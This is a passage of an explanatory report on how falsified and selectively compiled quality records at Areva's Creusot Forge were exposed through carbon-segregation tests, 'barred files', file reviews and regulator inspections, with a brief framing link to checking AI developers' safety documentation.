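# Falsified quality records in nuclear component manufacturing: how they were exposed, and what this means for checking AI safety documentation

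## What a nuclear quality record is and the ways it can be false

A nuclear quality record documents how a part of a nuclear plant was made, tested or inspected, and with what result. Examples include furnace charts, laboratory certificates for batches of steel, and tables of fuel-pellet diameters. The people who install, operate and license a part learn most of what they know about it from these records. Manufacturers, test laboratories and plant operators in France, Japan, South Korea and Britain have falsified such records or compiled them selectively, in some cases for years before anyone outside noticed. AI developers now publish comparable documents, in which they report tests of a model and argue that it is safe to use, and most readers cannot repeat the tests.

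### From ingot to delivered report

A reactor pressure vessel is the thick steel container that holds the nuclear fuel, with a dome at each end. Creusot Forge, a factory owned by the French reactor builder Areva, made the two domes for the Flamanville 3 reactor in Normandy in 2006 and 2007. ASN and IRSN's *Analysis of the procedure proposed by AREVA to prove adequate toughness* (2015) describes how the domes were made. ASN was the French nuclear safety regulator until 2025, when it became part of the new body ASNR. IRSN was the state institute that advised ASN.

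The upper dome started as a 157-tonne ingot with a target carbon content of 0.18%. The forge cropped about 20% off the top of the ingot and 9% off the bottom, where the steel's composition strays furthest from the average. It then pressed the rest into a blank 6.1 metres across and 45 centimetres thick, a step called upsetting. A first heat treatment drove out hydrogen. The forge then rough-machined the disc, heated it to about 1,025°C, pressed it into a dome, machined it again and gave it the "quality heat treatment", the heating and quenching that sets the steel's final strength and toughness. Final machining reduced the thickness to 232 millimetres, and inspectors scanned the whole volume with ultrasound for hidden flaws.

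At nearly every step, somebody has to record a number, such as the composition of the melt, the percentage cropped, the furnace temperature, or the time between the furnace and the quenching tank. Areva at first left that time off its list of important parameters, although it affects the steel near the surface.

The factory then cuts test pieces from metal that the finished part can spare. In a tensile test, a machine pulls a bar until it snaps. In an impact test, a pendulum breaks a notched bar, and the machine measures the energy the bar absorbs, in joules. A low figure means the steel is brittle. For equipment in the highest French safety class, the rules require at least 60 joules at 0°C, compared with 27 joules for ordinary pressure equipment. Chemical analysis measures the carbon content. The laboratory records its results on a certificate.

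All of this goes into the manufacturing file, the manufacturer's internal collection of records on one part. The customer receives a shorter document, called the end-of-manufacturing report or delivered report. *Revue des dossiers de fabrication Creusot Forge* (2017), by EDF, the utility that runs the French reactors, explains that the manufacturer draws up this report from documents in the file. So someone at the manufacturer decides what goes from the file into the report.

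Carbon segregation, which lies behind several of the French cases, begins while the ingot cools. The steel that solidifies first holds less carbon than the liquid around it, so the remaining liquid grows richer in carbon. In a large ingot, this leaves the bottom with less carbon than average and the top, along the central axis, with more. Too little carbon weakens the steel, and too much makes it less tough and harder to weld. Cropping the ingot removes the worst of both ends, but it did not remove enough for the Flamanville domes. Carbon in one zone exceeded the average by up to 50% (about 0.27% against a target of 0.18%), while comparable parts in older French reactors had stayed within 20 to 25%. The shape of the part also matters, because a forge making a ring-shaped shell drills out the ingot's carbon-rich core, whereas a dome is forged without a hole. IRSN (2019) lists other parts made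 from solid ingots, including the channel heads and tube sheets of steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to make steam.

### Why so much rests on the paper

An impact test destroys the test piece, and cutting one from the middle of a reactor dome would ruin the dome. Manufacturers instead test neighbouring metal from the same ingot and heat treatment, and the record gives the toughness of that metal. The reader has to assume that the rest of the part is similarly tough. Ultrasound can find a crack, and a portable spectrometer can measure the carbon at the surface, but neither measures how much energy the steel absorbs before it breaks.

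At Flamanville that assumption failed even though no number was falsified. Areva followed the industry's design code and tested the areas that mattered in use: the inner face, which would carry a stainless steel lining, and the rim, where the dome would be welded to the next part. The domes qualified under that code. The forge had deliberately placed the carbon-rich side of the ingot on the outer face, where no weld was planned, and Areva ran no mechanical tests at the centre of that face. ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor* explains that French rules from 2005 also require the manufacturer to test standard zones of the equipment, outside the welds and the most stressed areas.

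To test the centre, Areva had to sacrifice another dome that Creusot Forge had made with the same production settings under a different contract, and it took a core 80 millimetres wide from the middle. Before the test, Areva had told ASN that any leftover segregation would not affect the mechanical results. Six impact test pieces from the carbon-rich side gave 36, 52, 48, 47, 62 and 64 joules, an average of 52 against the required 60. Areva reported this to ASN at the end of 2014. The body of the Flamanville vessel, with its lower dome, had been in the reactor building since the start of that year.

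During manufacture, the forge had taken a few carbon readings on the blank to make sure that nobody turned it upside down. These readings already showed high carbon at the centre of the upper dome, but according to ASN and IRSN, nobody at the time asked where it came from or what effect it might have.

Reactor designers normally assume that equipment will sometimes fail, and provide other equipment to limit the consequences. The pressure vessel is an exception. The safety case, the argument on which the regulator licenses the plant, assumes that the vessel will not break and includes no measures in case it does. Engineers call this break preclusion. Safety then depends on good manufacture, proof of that manufacture, and inspection during operation. A French expert committee said in 2005 that the guarantee of quality rests jointly on the rules, the verification that people followed them, and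 the final check of the result, and that all three count equally. An outsider's evidence of the last two is mostly paper records. A false certificate for a fuse is serious, but one for the vessel is worse because the plant has no other equipment to limit the consequences if the vessel breaks.

### Who checks the record, and what each checker sees

| Checker | Part in the chain | What it normally sees |
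|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Makes and tests the part, writes the records | The whole manufacturing file |
| Customer, often a reactor builder | Orders the part and builds it into larger equipment | The delivered report, and whatever its staff look at on visits and audits |
| Third-party inspection body | Witnesses agreed steps, checks documents | The steps it attends and the documents that the works lays before it |
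| Licensee | Operates the plant and bears the first responsibility for its safety | The delivered report, usually by way of the reactor builder |
| Regulator | Enforces the rules | The technical files that the manufacturer submits, and what inspectors ask for at the works |

Only the manufacturer routinely works with the full file. The customer and the regulator can ask for it, but a report that looks complete gives them no reason to. When reviewers finally went through files at Creusot Forge, they found information on forging, heat treatment and tests that had not reached the customer or the regulator (ASN, *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant*, 2016).

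Since January 2008, ASN has required manufacturers to submit an acceptable qualification file before anyone pours steel for a new component covered by its technical qualification rules. The file covers the required properties, the risk that they vary within the part, and the tests that would reveal such variation. Because the file is a plan, it contains little about how the part was actually made. For that, ASN depends on inspections at the works and on the other checkers. In its annual report for 2023, ASN named manufacturers, suppliers and licensees, but not itself, as the key links in the inspection chain.

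Long supply chains make this worse. *Managing Counterfeit and Fraudulent Items in the Nuclear Industry* (2019), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report that draws on work by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, describes how each tier of suppliers relies on the tier before it to verify and document quality. Each tier then does its own receipt inspection, which relies heavily on the accompanying papers. If a steel mill's certificate is false, every later document that relies on it repeats the error, even if its author is honest. Five checks that rely on the same report therefore give not much more assurance than one.

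### Six faults

A record can mislead in several ways, and they call for different checks. The examples below are invented, and use the 60-joule requirement.

| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The author enters something wrong and believes it | A technician reads 67 joules and types 76. |
| Omission | The author leaves out a required fact in order to mislead | The dome went through the quality heat treatment twice, and the delivered report mentions one. |
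| Altered value | Someone replaces a real result with another | The test gave 54 joules and a supervisor changes it to 64. |
| Invented value | Someone enters a result with no test behind it | Nobody broke the last test piece, and a clerk writes 71 joules for it. |
| Forged certificate | Someone passes off a document as coming from a body that did not issue it in that form | A trader copies a laboratory's letterhead for steel the laboratory never received. |
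| Curated selection | Someone picks true results so that the whole misleads | The works breaks twelve test pieces and reports the six that passed. |

An honest error differs from other kinds of false record in intent, which is rarely clear from a single page. A technician who types 76 instead of 67 gains nothing if 67 would also have passed. But if every error in a file turns a failing result into a passing one, a reader has grounds to doubt that they are honest errors.

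An altered value usually has an original in a laboratory notebook or a test machine's memory, and comparing the two exposes the change. An invented value has no original, so a checker has to look for signs that the test never happened, such as the lack of a broken test piece or any recorded machine time, or a signature from someone who was away that day. The quickest way to check for a forged certificate is to ask the organization that supposedly issued it. Even if the numbers on a forged certificate are correct, the reader can't rely on them without knowing where they came from.

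Omission and curated selection are harder to detect from the delivered report, because every line in it can be true. An omission breaches a requirement to report something, so a checker who knows what the report must contain can look for what is missing. Curated selection may breach no such requirement. If the rules call for six results and the manufacturer supplies six, a checker could detect the selection only by knowing how many test pieces the manufacturer broke, and that number is in the manufacturing file, if anywhere.

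Leaving out a test can also be right. In the tests on the sister dome, two tensile pieces broke outside the standard range. Areva declared those tests invalid, and two substitutes gave compliant values. This looks much like the invented example of the factory with twelve pieces, except that the published account includes the discarded tests and the reason for discarding them, so a reader can disagree with the decision.

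From here on, a "falsified record" means one in which the author states something they know to be untrue, or leaves out a required fact in order to mislead. The term does not cover curated records, since each entry in a curated record may be true.

### The official terms

Nuclear organisations group these problems under "counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items", or CFSI. The IAEA defines a counterfeit item as one made, refurbished or altered without authorisation to pass for an original product. A fraudulent item is one misrepresented with intent to deceive, for instance with a falsified certificate. A suspect item shows some sign that it may not be genuine, though investigation may clear it. In law, counterfeiting is a kind of fraud, but the industry mostly uses "counterfeit" for the object and "fraud" for the paperwork. Nearly all the cases of interest here are paperwork frauds. *Securing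 the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024) points out that other sectors use other definitions.

A non-conformity is any departure from a requirement, whether or not it is hidden. The requirement may come from the regulations, the contract, the technical rules the manufacturer has chosen or the plant's internal rules. ASN asked EDF to have the Creusot files checked against all of these. Non-conformities also occur in honest manufacturing, where the manufacturer can report them openly and the customer can accept them.

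The definitions do not settle whether a sound part with a false certificate counts as genuine. The IAEA calls an item genuine only if it was made and certified without intent to deceive, and it treats every other item as non-conforming. *Countering Counterfeit, Fraudulent and Suspect Items in the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019), from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, adopts these definitions but also describes some frauds as involving genuine items with false test certificates. The IAEA's stricter reading seems better for anyone who has to rely on the record, because without a true certificate they don't know the part is sound until someone shows it by other means.

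The French regulator, ASN, first used "irregularity" for any intentional modification, alteration or omission of certain information or data. After several cases from 2015 onwards, including Creusot Forge, it began gradually moving to "counterfeit, falsification or suspected fraud" (CFS in its English reports), to come closer to international usage. The new term is also more direct about what may have happened, and a case that starts as a deviation from nuclear rules can end in court as criminal fraud. ASN gives the example of a signature certifying that someone carried out an activity correctly when they had not. ASNR's *Inspection n° INSNP-DEP-2026-1079* (2026), a letter about a June 2026 inspection of a component works, still lists the prevention, detection and treatment of "irrégularités" among its themes.

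## How the marked files at Creusot Forge were found

The evidence that Creusot Forge had falsified records was in its own archive for decades. Areva's internal inspectors, EDF and ASN all checked the forge's work, and none of them noticed. The search that found the evidence began with a toughness test on a dome similar to the two at Flamanville. When reviewers later read the files on the Flamanville domes, they found nothing irregular.

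The fullest account is OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2016), the minutes of a hearing that the French parliament's science and technology office held on 25 October that year. The low impact-test results of late 2014 came from a core that Areva had cut from a dome made for an American project. Pierre Pochitaloff-Uvale, who led a working group on the vessel for a public transparency committee, told the hearing that Areva took the core in 2012 but analysed it only in 2014.

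ASN made the anomaly public on 7 April 2015 and asked Areva and EDF to find out whether other large parts in French reactors contained too much carbon. It also asked for a much broader review of the quality of manufacturing at Areva's works. ASN had more than a single bad toughness result to justify that review. Rémy Catteau, its director for pressure equipment, called the vessel "l'écart de trop" (one deviation too many) and told the hearing that ASN had recorded many deviations in the forge's products, most of them between 2012 and 2015.

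### A first review that went back to 2010

Areva started its review of the forge in April 2015 and gave the work to an outside firm. Its stated aims included continuing "the improvements made since purchasing the forge in 2006" (World Nuclear News, *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks*, 2016). ASN received the conclusions in October 2015. According to ASN (2016), the review was "relatively superficial" and went back only to 2010, so it could not give a complete picture of how the forge worked, how good its parts were or what its staff thought about safety. At the end of 2015 ASN asked Areva to extend the review back to at least 2004, when the forge made its first parts for the EPR, the reactor model under construction at Flamanville.

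The review prompted by the Flamanville domes had therefore left out 2006 and 2007, when the forge made them. The period a review covers should at least start early enough to include the event that prompted it.

The 2010 start date was probably not the review's main weakness. Bernard Fontana, the head of Areva NP (Areva's reactor business, since renamed Framatome), told the OPECST hearing that some of the bad practices had continued until 2012, so the period under review included about two years of them. But Fontana described the inspection of manufacturing files as part of a second phase, which Areva ordered because the first report had not reached a conclusion on everything it was meant to cover. If the first phase looked mainly at procedures and current practice, an earlier start date alone would not have helped much.

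Areva's *Point d'étape qualité* (2016), a press statement from that September, instead describes a single audit, launched in April 2015, of manufacturing files going back to the start of production at the site. This conflicts with ASN's notice from four months earlier and with what Fontana, Areva NP's chief, told parliament a month later. The two-phase version seems more reliable. Fontana had been in the job for a week, so he was passing on what colleagues had told him, but he had little reason to make the first review look worse than it was.

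### What the marks were

In the second phase, the same outside firm opened the manufacturing files. In early 2016 it found several documents that reported the same test on the same part but contradicted each other. Some had lines drawn on them, and the forge's staff called the files containing these documents "dossiers barrés", or barred files. Catteau described the mark as a double bar in the margin, while Fontana described bars on the cover page.

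Catteau also explained that the double bar indicated deviations that had stayed inside Creusot Forge and that neither EDF nor ASN had heard about. Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, joined a multinational inspection of the forge in late 2016. They gave the same account in *Trip Report* (2017), writing that the marked files contained documentation that differed from the final documentation supplied to the customer with the forging.

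The differences took several forms:

- chemical or mechanical test values that someone had changed or left out of the delivered report
- forging operations that nobody could trace properly
- departures from the forge's internal specifications that it had neither declared nor dealt with.

*Gazette 281*, a newsletter from the French scientists' association GSIEN, adds that some barred files held test reports with unrounded values, or records of operations that did not appear in the buyer's file. Rounding is often harmless, but if a rule requires at least 60 joules, it can turn a failing result of 59.6 into a passing 60.

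The forge was sometimes frank in its internal papers. On a deviation sheet for a steam generator at Fessenheim 2, it wrote that it could not crop the ingot because the part would come out too short, and that the solution was to carry on with manufacture.

Customers learned of the marks before ASN's public notice. EDF says it discovered them in March 2016, and Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano noted that Areva wrote to the American purchasers the same month. Areva gave ASN the initial results on 25 April, according to ASN, or 26 April, according to World Nuclear News. They showed irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, of which about 50 appeared to be in service in French plants. On 3 May, Euronews' *Probe indicates falsified documents in Flamanville nuclear plant construction* (2016) reported Areva saying it could not rule out falsification.

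### Who made them, and why

Nobody at the hearing said who had drawn the bars or when the practice started. Areva interviewed current and former employees to find out how it had worked, and Fontana appealed to staff and pensioners for help. He said he had disciplined the most senior person involved, but did not name them. He thought that in many cases people had not been rigorous, and that in a few they had seriously breached the rules, for instance by writing different values on acceptance documents. Dominique Minière, who ran EDF's nuclear fleet, said the people who did these things had not necessarily realised the possible consequences.

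The purpose of the mark can therefore only be inferred. The forge's staff marked the page and kept it when they could have thrown it away, which suggests that they wanted to know the real history of a part while keeping it from the customer. A mark would also have warned a colleague not to hand over the wrong file. At the hearing, Monique Sené, a physicist who spoke for the local information committees around French nuclear sites, said that since some people had kept a trace of the measured results, they might be willing to pass them on, and that the industry should listen to whistleblowers.

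A single culprit is unlikely, because the affected parts go back to 1965 and the forge had three owners between 2003 and 2008 alone. For the mark to last that long, staff had to explain it to new colleagues, so many people must have known about it at some point. Its meaning may have changed over time. For example, a bar from the 1970s could stand for an unrounded figure and a later one for a missing operation.

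The practice seemed to end in 2012, and Minière suggested this was because the forge's quality control stopped reporting to production managers that year. He added that reviewers had not yet analysed all the files, so the date was provisional.

### From marked files to all files

In April 2016 Areva searched more than 9,000 files, at the works and in its archives, for the double bars. The forge also supplied other industries, so many of the files had nothing to do with nuclear power. Areva found 430 marked files, a little under 5% of the total, and 283 of them concerned nuclear parts. Catteau said the search was a lot of work but relatively simple, because the searchers only had to look for the bars.

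Checking only the marked files was not enough, because the forge's own staff had chosen which files to mark. A file without a bar could be clean, or staff might not have bothered to mark it or might not have wanted to draw attention to it. Someone had to open a sample of the unmarked files to find out.

Areva checked unmarked files in July 2016 and found deviations similar to those in the marked files. Catteau said the check followed a request from ASN. That summer, EDF reread all the manufacturing files for the steam generators it was about to install at Gravelines 5. It found what Minière called a major irregularity in an unmarked file from the early 2010s.

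| Gravelines 5 steam generator, impact tests | First piece | Second piece | Third piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report in the forge's archive | 42 J | 42 J | 165 J |
| Test report in the file sent to ASN | 98 J | 120 J | 165 J |
| Required by regulation | 60 J | 60 J | 60 J |

Of the three results, only the two that failed had been changed. These are altered values, in the terms used earlier, and comparing two sheets of paper was enough to expose them. The file had no bar to flag the changes. If Areva had treated the marked files as the whole problem, it would have missed the clearest alteration in the case, and EDF would have installed the steam generator.

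Areva then extended the audit to every file on a nuclear part, about 6,000 in all, and reviewers began reading them in September 2016. Areva and EDF agreed on the method and gave priority to reactors in operation. For each part, the reviewers had to compare the internal papers with the delivered report, to see whether the forge had withheld or changed anything, and with the requirements, to see whether the part conformed. A file can fail one comparison and pass the other, because a manufacturer may conceal something that broke no outside rule or openly report something that did.

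For Flamanville 3, EDF planned to reread the files on all 93 components that the forge had made. It had finished three by the time of the hearing. The two files on the vessel's domes contained no irregularity. In the third, on a steam generator, the reviewers found that the forge had cropped too little off an ingot. According to Catteau, the forge should have removed 22% but removed only 10%, and the file that ASN had held until July 2016 recorded 23%.

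The work took longer than Areva had predicted. ASN's *OPECST hearing on the anomalies and irregularities detected on nuclear pressure equipment* (2016) records that Areva estimated one year. Pierre-Franck Chevet, ASN's chairman, expected that reading the files almost page by page would take one or two years. ASN later set the end date at 31 December 2018.

ASN also used the reactors' refuelling stops to keep the review on schedule. According to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017), a decision of 15 September 2017 required EDF to submit the results for each reactor at least two months before its planned restart, and permission to restart would depend on ASN's analysis of them. A late review would therefore delay the restart and cost EDF electricity sales.

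Areva also looked at its works in Saint-Marcel and Jeumont, where it had found nothing comparable by October 2016. It repeated nearly 4,000 tensile tests because it had already found problems with how the laboratory at Le Creusot carried them out. In 2017 ASN asked EDF to extend the review to cast components and to important non-nuclear components made at Le Creusot and installed on working reactors.

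### Two classes of deviation

The full review looked for any departure from a requirement that applied when the forge made the part. Some requirements were internal, such as the forge's own procedures and material specifications. Others were external, set by the customer's contract, regulations or a published technical code that the manufacturer had agreed to follow.

The American cases show what an internal deviation looks like. Four of the marked files concerned parts in US plants, and Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano read six discrepancy notices from files on three of those plants:

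| Part | What the forge's rules said | What happened | Outside code (ASME, the American mechanical engineers' code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement vessel head, Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | Minimum aluminium and nickel content | Both were too low | Composition met the code |
| Upper and lower pressuriser shells, Millstone 2 (two notices) | No third austenitisation, a heat treatment that re-forms the steel's grain | The forge did a third | Sets no limit on the number |
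| Three steam generator shells, VC Summer 1 (three notices) | A temperature range for gauging, the step that presses a shell into a round shape | One was too hot and two were too cold | Final mechanical tests were acceptable |

All six broke the forge's rules, but the inspectors concluded that the parts still met the applicable code. The Gravelines results are in the other class, because 42 joules is below the figure in the French regulations.

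A deviation from a manufacturer's internal procedure can be more than a paperwork problem. The manufacturer's own limits can be tighter than the code's, as the limits on aluminium and nickel were, so a part that misses them may still have some margin. But the procedure also supports the assumption that a few test pieces represent the whole part. If the forge worked a shell at the wrong temperature, a reader has to ask whether the test pieces were worked at that temperature too. The VC Summer shells were heat-treated afterwards to relieve stress, and the inspectors considered this along with the test results.

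The class of a deviation doesn't indicate whether the record was honest. All six American deviations were classed as internal, yet they all came from marked files. At the hearing, Chevet made a related distinction between two things the forge had done, both of which he considered unacceptable: it had failed to inform its customer and the regulator, and it had produced documents that looked like falsifications. An undeclared third heat treatment is an example of the first, and changing 42 joules to 98 is an example of the second.

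### The counts

The published figures seem to contradict each other until one looks at what each of them counts.

| When | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | About 400 | Parts made since 1965 with irregularities, for all customers | ASN |
| April 2016 | About 50 | Those parts that appeared to be in service in France | ASN |
| April 2016 | 430 | Marked files, including 283 on nuclear parts | OPECST |
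| October 2016 | 88 | Irregularities affecting French reactors in operation | OPECST |
| October 2016 | 19 | Irregularities on 12 components for Flamanville 3 | OPECST |
| September 2017 | 89 | Irregularities affecting operating reactors, from the first investigations | ASN |
| September 2017 | 601 | Deviations of any kind, in the files for 12 reactors | ASN |

One part can have several irregularities, so about 50 parts could have 88 between them. The number for operating reactors rose gradually as the analysis went on. In June 2016 ASN reported that EDF had characterised 79 of the 80 irregularities known by then. ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*, a list from later that year, has 87 for operating reactors, 20 for Flamanville 3 and one for a steam generator not yet in service. The list also covers packaging for transporting radioactive material.

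The figures 89 and 601 count different things, so the increase does not mean that reviewers had found nearly seven times as much fraud. The 89 are irregularities, which ASN had described as inconsistencies, modifications or omissions in the production files, and by Fontana's account many came from a lack of rigour. The 601 are deviations of any kind, and may include many that nobody tried to hide. They average about 50 for each of the 12 reactors. France had 58 reactors at the time, so the fleet's total must have been much higher unless those 12 were very unusual.

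Power Magazine's *Records Analysis Complete at Le Creusot Forge, Nuclear Parts Production Ramped Up* reports that this work was complete for France. By then, Framatome had identified and characterised the deviations in all 1,925 records for forgings installed in French reactors, and had found no part delivered to EDF that was unfit for service. The rest of the 6,000 files concern parts not installed in French reactors, many of them presumably exports.

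### The criminal inquiry

ASN's inspectors can visit a factory and ask for documents, but they cannot search it for hidden papers. Chevet told the hearing that detecting this kind of fraud requires judicial powers, and that he did not see how an administrative body could replace the courts. ASN had therefore reported the facts to the public prosecutor under article 40 of the French code of criminal procedure.

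In December 2016, Mallet, Labbé and Felix reported in *French court probes forged documents case at Areva nuclear foundry* (Reuters) that the Paris prosecutor's office had opened an investigation. A judicial official told them that the alleged offences were forgery, use of forged documents, endangerment of lives and aggravated deception, and that the police would take over the case. Areva said that nobody had informed it of the investigation but that it would cooperate. It is unclear what has happened to the inquiry since. Opening an investigation does not establish that anyone committed a crime, and the evidence that the forge altered records comes from the technical review.

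### Would the files have come to light anyway?

The audit might have happened even if the core from the American dome had passed its impact tests in 2014, because Areva and EDF both name other reasons for it. Fontana said that in early 2015 Areva had found irregularities in the use of the tensile test machines in its laboratory at Le Creusot. Minière gave some weight to the vessel, but more to tensile results that EDF's own metallurgy centre had obtained on equipment from the forge. In its press statement of September 2016, Areva did not mention the vessel and said that its quality department had noticed anomalies in some of the documents.

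These accounts make it quite likely that some audit of the forge would have taken place in 2015 in any case. It is less certain that the audit would have reached the archive, because problems with a tensile machine are a reason to examine the laboratory and repeat the tests, as Areva did, but less obviously a reason to open a file from 1965.

The first review is the best evidence on this point. All of these reasons applied to it, and there was also a public scandal over the vessel of France's newest reactor, yet it ended in October 2015 without uncovering the marked files. The second phase found them within a few months, after ASN had rejected the first. Areva says it extended the review because the first report was incomplete, so ASN's pressure may not have been the only cause. But ASN had been recording deviations at the forge since 2012, and Tronchet's *Cuve de l'EPR de Flamanville* reports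 that it had warned EDF about the forge's quality as early as December 2005. According to Catteau, the vessel led ASN to ask for a thorough examination of past practices.

Areva and EDF had an interest in saying they discovered the problem themselves, and ASN had an interest in saying it forced them to. The order of events does not depend on their motives, and it supports ASN's version. Minière said that EDF reread the Gravelines 5 files because of existing questions about the forge, so EDF's discovery there was not independent either.

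So the files would probably not have been found in 2016 if the impact tests had passed. A former employee or another bad batch of parts might have exposed them later, but neither had done so in the more than forty years that the practice went on. The practice also seems to have stopped by 2016, so an auditor who looked only at new work would have been less and less likely to find it.

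## What supplier audits of the forge saw and missed

Auditors and inspectors visited Creusot Forge often in the ten years before the marked files were discovered, and many of them found faults. ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017) lists 49 ASN inspections at Le Creusot between 2005 and April 2017, about four a year. None of those before 2016 exposed the altered records. Anyone designing a supplier audit to find falsification should look at which records the earlier auditors opened, who chose them, and what happened after the audits.

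### ASN's warnings from 2005

ASN has published six of the letters it sent about the forge. It dates the first, a warning to EDF, to 16 December 2005, while the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives 12 December. According to the magazine, ASN wrote that manufacturing irregularities at the forge raised questions about the quality of the forge's work, and urged EDF to monitor closely how the forge applied the safety rules. "Irregularities" probably meant manufacturing faults here, since ASN only later narrowed the term to mean intentional alteration. The campaign group WISE International quotes phrases such as "numerous incidents" and "discrepancies during inspections" from the 2005 and 2006 letters.

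Roland Desbordes, president of CRIIRAD, a French association with its own radioactivity laboratory, described the aftermath in sworn evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 22* (2018), he said that crisis meetings took place in early January 2006. The head of French nuclear safety visited the forge at the end of that month and later said he had come back "effondré" (devastated). In August 2006 ASN gave Areva two months to explain how it would prove that the steel in the Flamanville domes was uniform. The forge cast the steel for the upper dome in September without answering. ASN asked again three months later, and the forge cast the lower dome. Desbordes said no penalty followed. He thought that before a 2006 law ASN could do little except write letters, because it could shut an installation only if it showed an immediate danger.

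ASN's inspectors could choose which documents to ask for, but they were unlikely to ask for a second version of a test report if they didn't know one existed. Desbordes, a critic of the system who works from published documents, said that ASN mostly sees what firms are willing to show it and spot-checks a tiny share of operations. ASN's own chairman made a similar point when he told parliament that his inspectors cannot search a factory.

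In the letters, EDF was asked to watch the forge more closely and Areva was asked to justify its steel. Neither request would have led anyone to compare an old manufacturing file with the report the customer had received. Desbordes said that the forge was under reinforced surveillance from 2006, but that the most serious cases date from after Areva bought it that year. More frequent visits did not help while the visitors kept looking at the same kinds of document.

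### The forge's own audits, 2011 to 2014

The forge also audited itself. De Clercq reports for Reuters that the inspection firm Lloyd's Register Apave reviewed the records of these internal audits in 2015 and found that the auditors had made more than 40 negative findings about quality in each year from 2011 to 2014. The forge had not comprehensively analyzed their root causes, and it kept missing its own deadlines for closing non-conformities. Lloyd's Register Apave warned that managers might therefore be overlooking wider problems that the findings had in common.

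It is unclear which records the internal auditors opened. A high number of findings doesn't show falsification, because an honest factory with diligent auditors may also report 40 faults a year. It is more worrying that the number stayed high while the forge was slow to close old findings, which suggests that it corrected individual faults without fixing their causes.

Sorting the 160 findings by furnace, laboratory, type of test and type of document might have revealed a pattern. If many concerned test reports, for example, that would have been a reason to compare the original reports with the versions the customers had. The internal auditors were better placed to do this than any outsider, because the archive was on their own site. But they worked for the company whose parts would have failed, and until 2012 the forge's quality control reported to production managers.

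### The Lloyd's Register Apave audit of 2015

Lloyd's Register Apave was also the outside firm that reviewed the forge for Areva in 2015. According to World Nuclear News' *Areva reviews forging inspections*, the review was due to start on 4 May and take at least two months. De Clercq writes that the auditors interviewed staff and made their checks in June and July. They found that the forge had generally organised and controlled its activities well since 2010, but they could not reach an overall conclusion about earlier years. The findings are public because the anti-nuclear group Sortir du nucléaire obtained the report from ASN through a freedom of information request.

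Areva also strongly influenced what the auditors looked at. In a January 2017 letter reprinted in GSIEN (2017), ASN noted that Areva had either analysed the forge's failings itself or set the scope of the analyses and supplied the input data. ASN added that this did not give the best guarantee of independence.

The favourable finding covers a period when the forge was still altering records. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Areva said the problems found by that stage of the review concerned manufacturing before 2012. The altered impact tests for Gravelines 5 date from the early 2010s. A forge can be well organised and still falsify records, since keeping two versions of a file and marking the private one takes some organisation.

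The auditors' statement that they had "no overall conclusion" about the years before 2010 was more useful. It meant that nobody had checked most of the parts in service, though a reader could mistake it for a formality at the end of a long report. ASN rejected the review as too superficial, and in the second phase the auditors opened the manufacturing files.

### The six-country inspection of 2016

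Inspectors from six countries visited the forge from 28 November to 2 December 2016 under the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, through which nuclear regulators share inspections of suppliers. Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano, who took part, list a team of 11: three from France, two each from Britain, China and the United States, and one each from Canada and Finland. The team heard presentations by the forge and Areva, read documents, interviewed staff, walked through the workshop and watched forging.

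By then the marked files were public knowledge, so the visit did not test whether inspectors could find falsification unaided. According to ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant*, the inspectors set out to examine how Areva was reviewing the files and what it had changed in its organisation, techniques and safety culture. They worked from a common list of quality-management criteria. They mainly read Areva's action plan, review guides and some finished reviews, although the two Americans also read discrepancy notices from marked files.

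ASN followed up with 18 requests for corrective action and 14 requests for further information. Several of them concern faults that would weaken any review of records:

- Areva had analysed why staff produced irregular records, but it had not analysed why its quality system and internal inspectors failed to notice them.
- The review guides did not require reviewers to state which specifications, codes and standards they had checked a part against, so a reader could not tell what "no deviation" meant.
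- The guide for delivered parts left out checks of dimensional measurements, visual examinations and non-destructive tests such as ultrasound.
- Reviewers had signed off a shell from the Bugey 5 reactor vessel using an older version of the guide, to which Areva later added further checks.

ASN also told Areva to record any information that the rules required but the archive lacked. A reviewer who only compares numbers that appear in both documents will miss a test that both leave out.

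Areva had meanwhile put its own inspection unit, EIRA, in charge of monitoring production at the forge. EIRA used the general guides that Areva applied to all its suppliers, and planned to use them more often. Its guide for heat treatment had no specific check for the parameters that the forge considered critical during quenching. ASN said the guides would not guarantee robust monitoring unless Areva adapted them to the forge's processes. ASN's inspectors also found that EIRA's monitoring did not cover fraud and that, nine months after the first discoveries, Areva had no check in operation aimed at irregular practices. A fraud-detection programme was still in preparation, and ASN asked for quick action.

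The inspection also raised doubts about the machinery. Rémy Catteau of ASN told Reuters in March 2017 that the forge lacked the right equipment to make reactor parts (interview reposted by rstuartcih, 2019, in *Safety Culture in the News*). Auditors rarely consider equipment when they check records, but they should. If a forge struggles to meet a specification and its delivered reports show hardly any failures, an auditor has reason to look for the failures in its archive.

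Commercial production had stopped in late 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reports that before any restart ASN would check that Areva's action plan was complete and that the steps already taken had worked. ASN inspected the forge again on 12 July 2017. ASN's *Contrôle de la fabrication des équipements sous pression nucléaires (ESPN)* (2017) reports that the plan matched the known causes reasonably well and that staff were committed to it. But Areva had barely looked at causes outside the forge, in the other parts of the company that should have noticed the problems.

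The July inspectors also checked how operators on the shop floor carried out one procedure, which was taking a sample of the steel during forging to measure its hydrogen content. The sheet that travels with the part referred to a written procedure, but the operators were using a separate instruction with a different time limit for taking the sample. Areva's staff confirmed that the sheets did not mention most such instructions. Someone could therefore record in good faith that an operator had followed the written procedure when the operator had followed a different instruction.

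### Two British checks

The forge had made some of the forgings in Sizewell B, a working British reactor, and was a key supplier to Hinkley Point C, which was under construction. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used a different kind of check for each plant.

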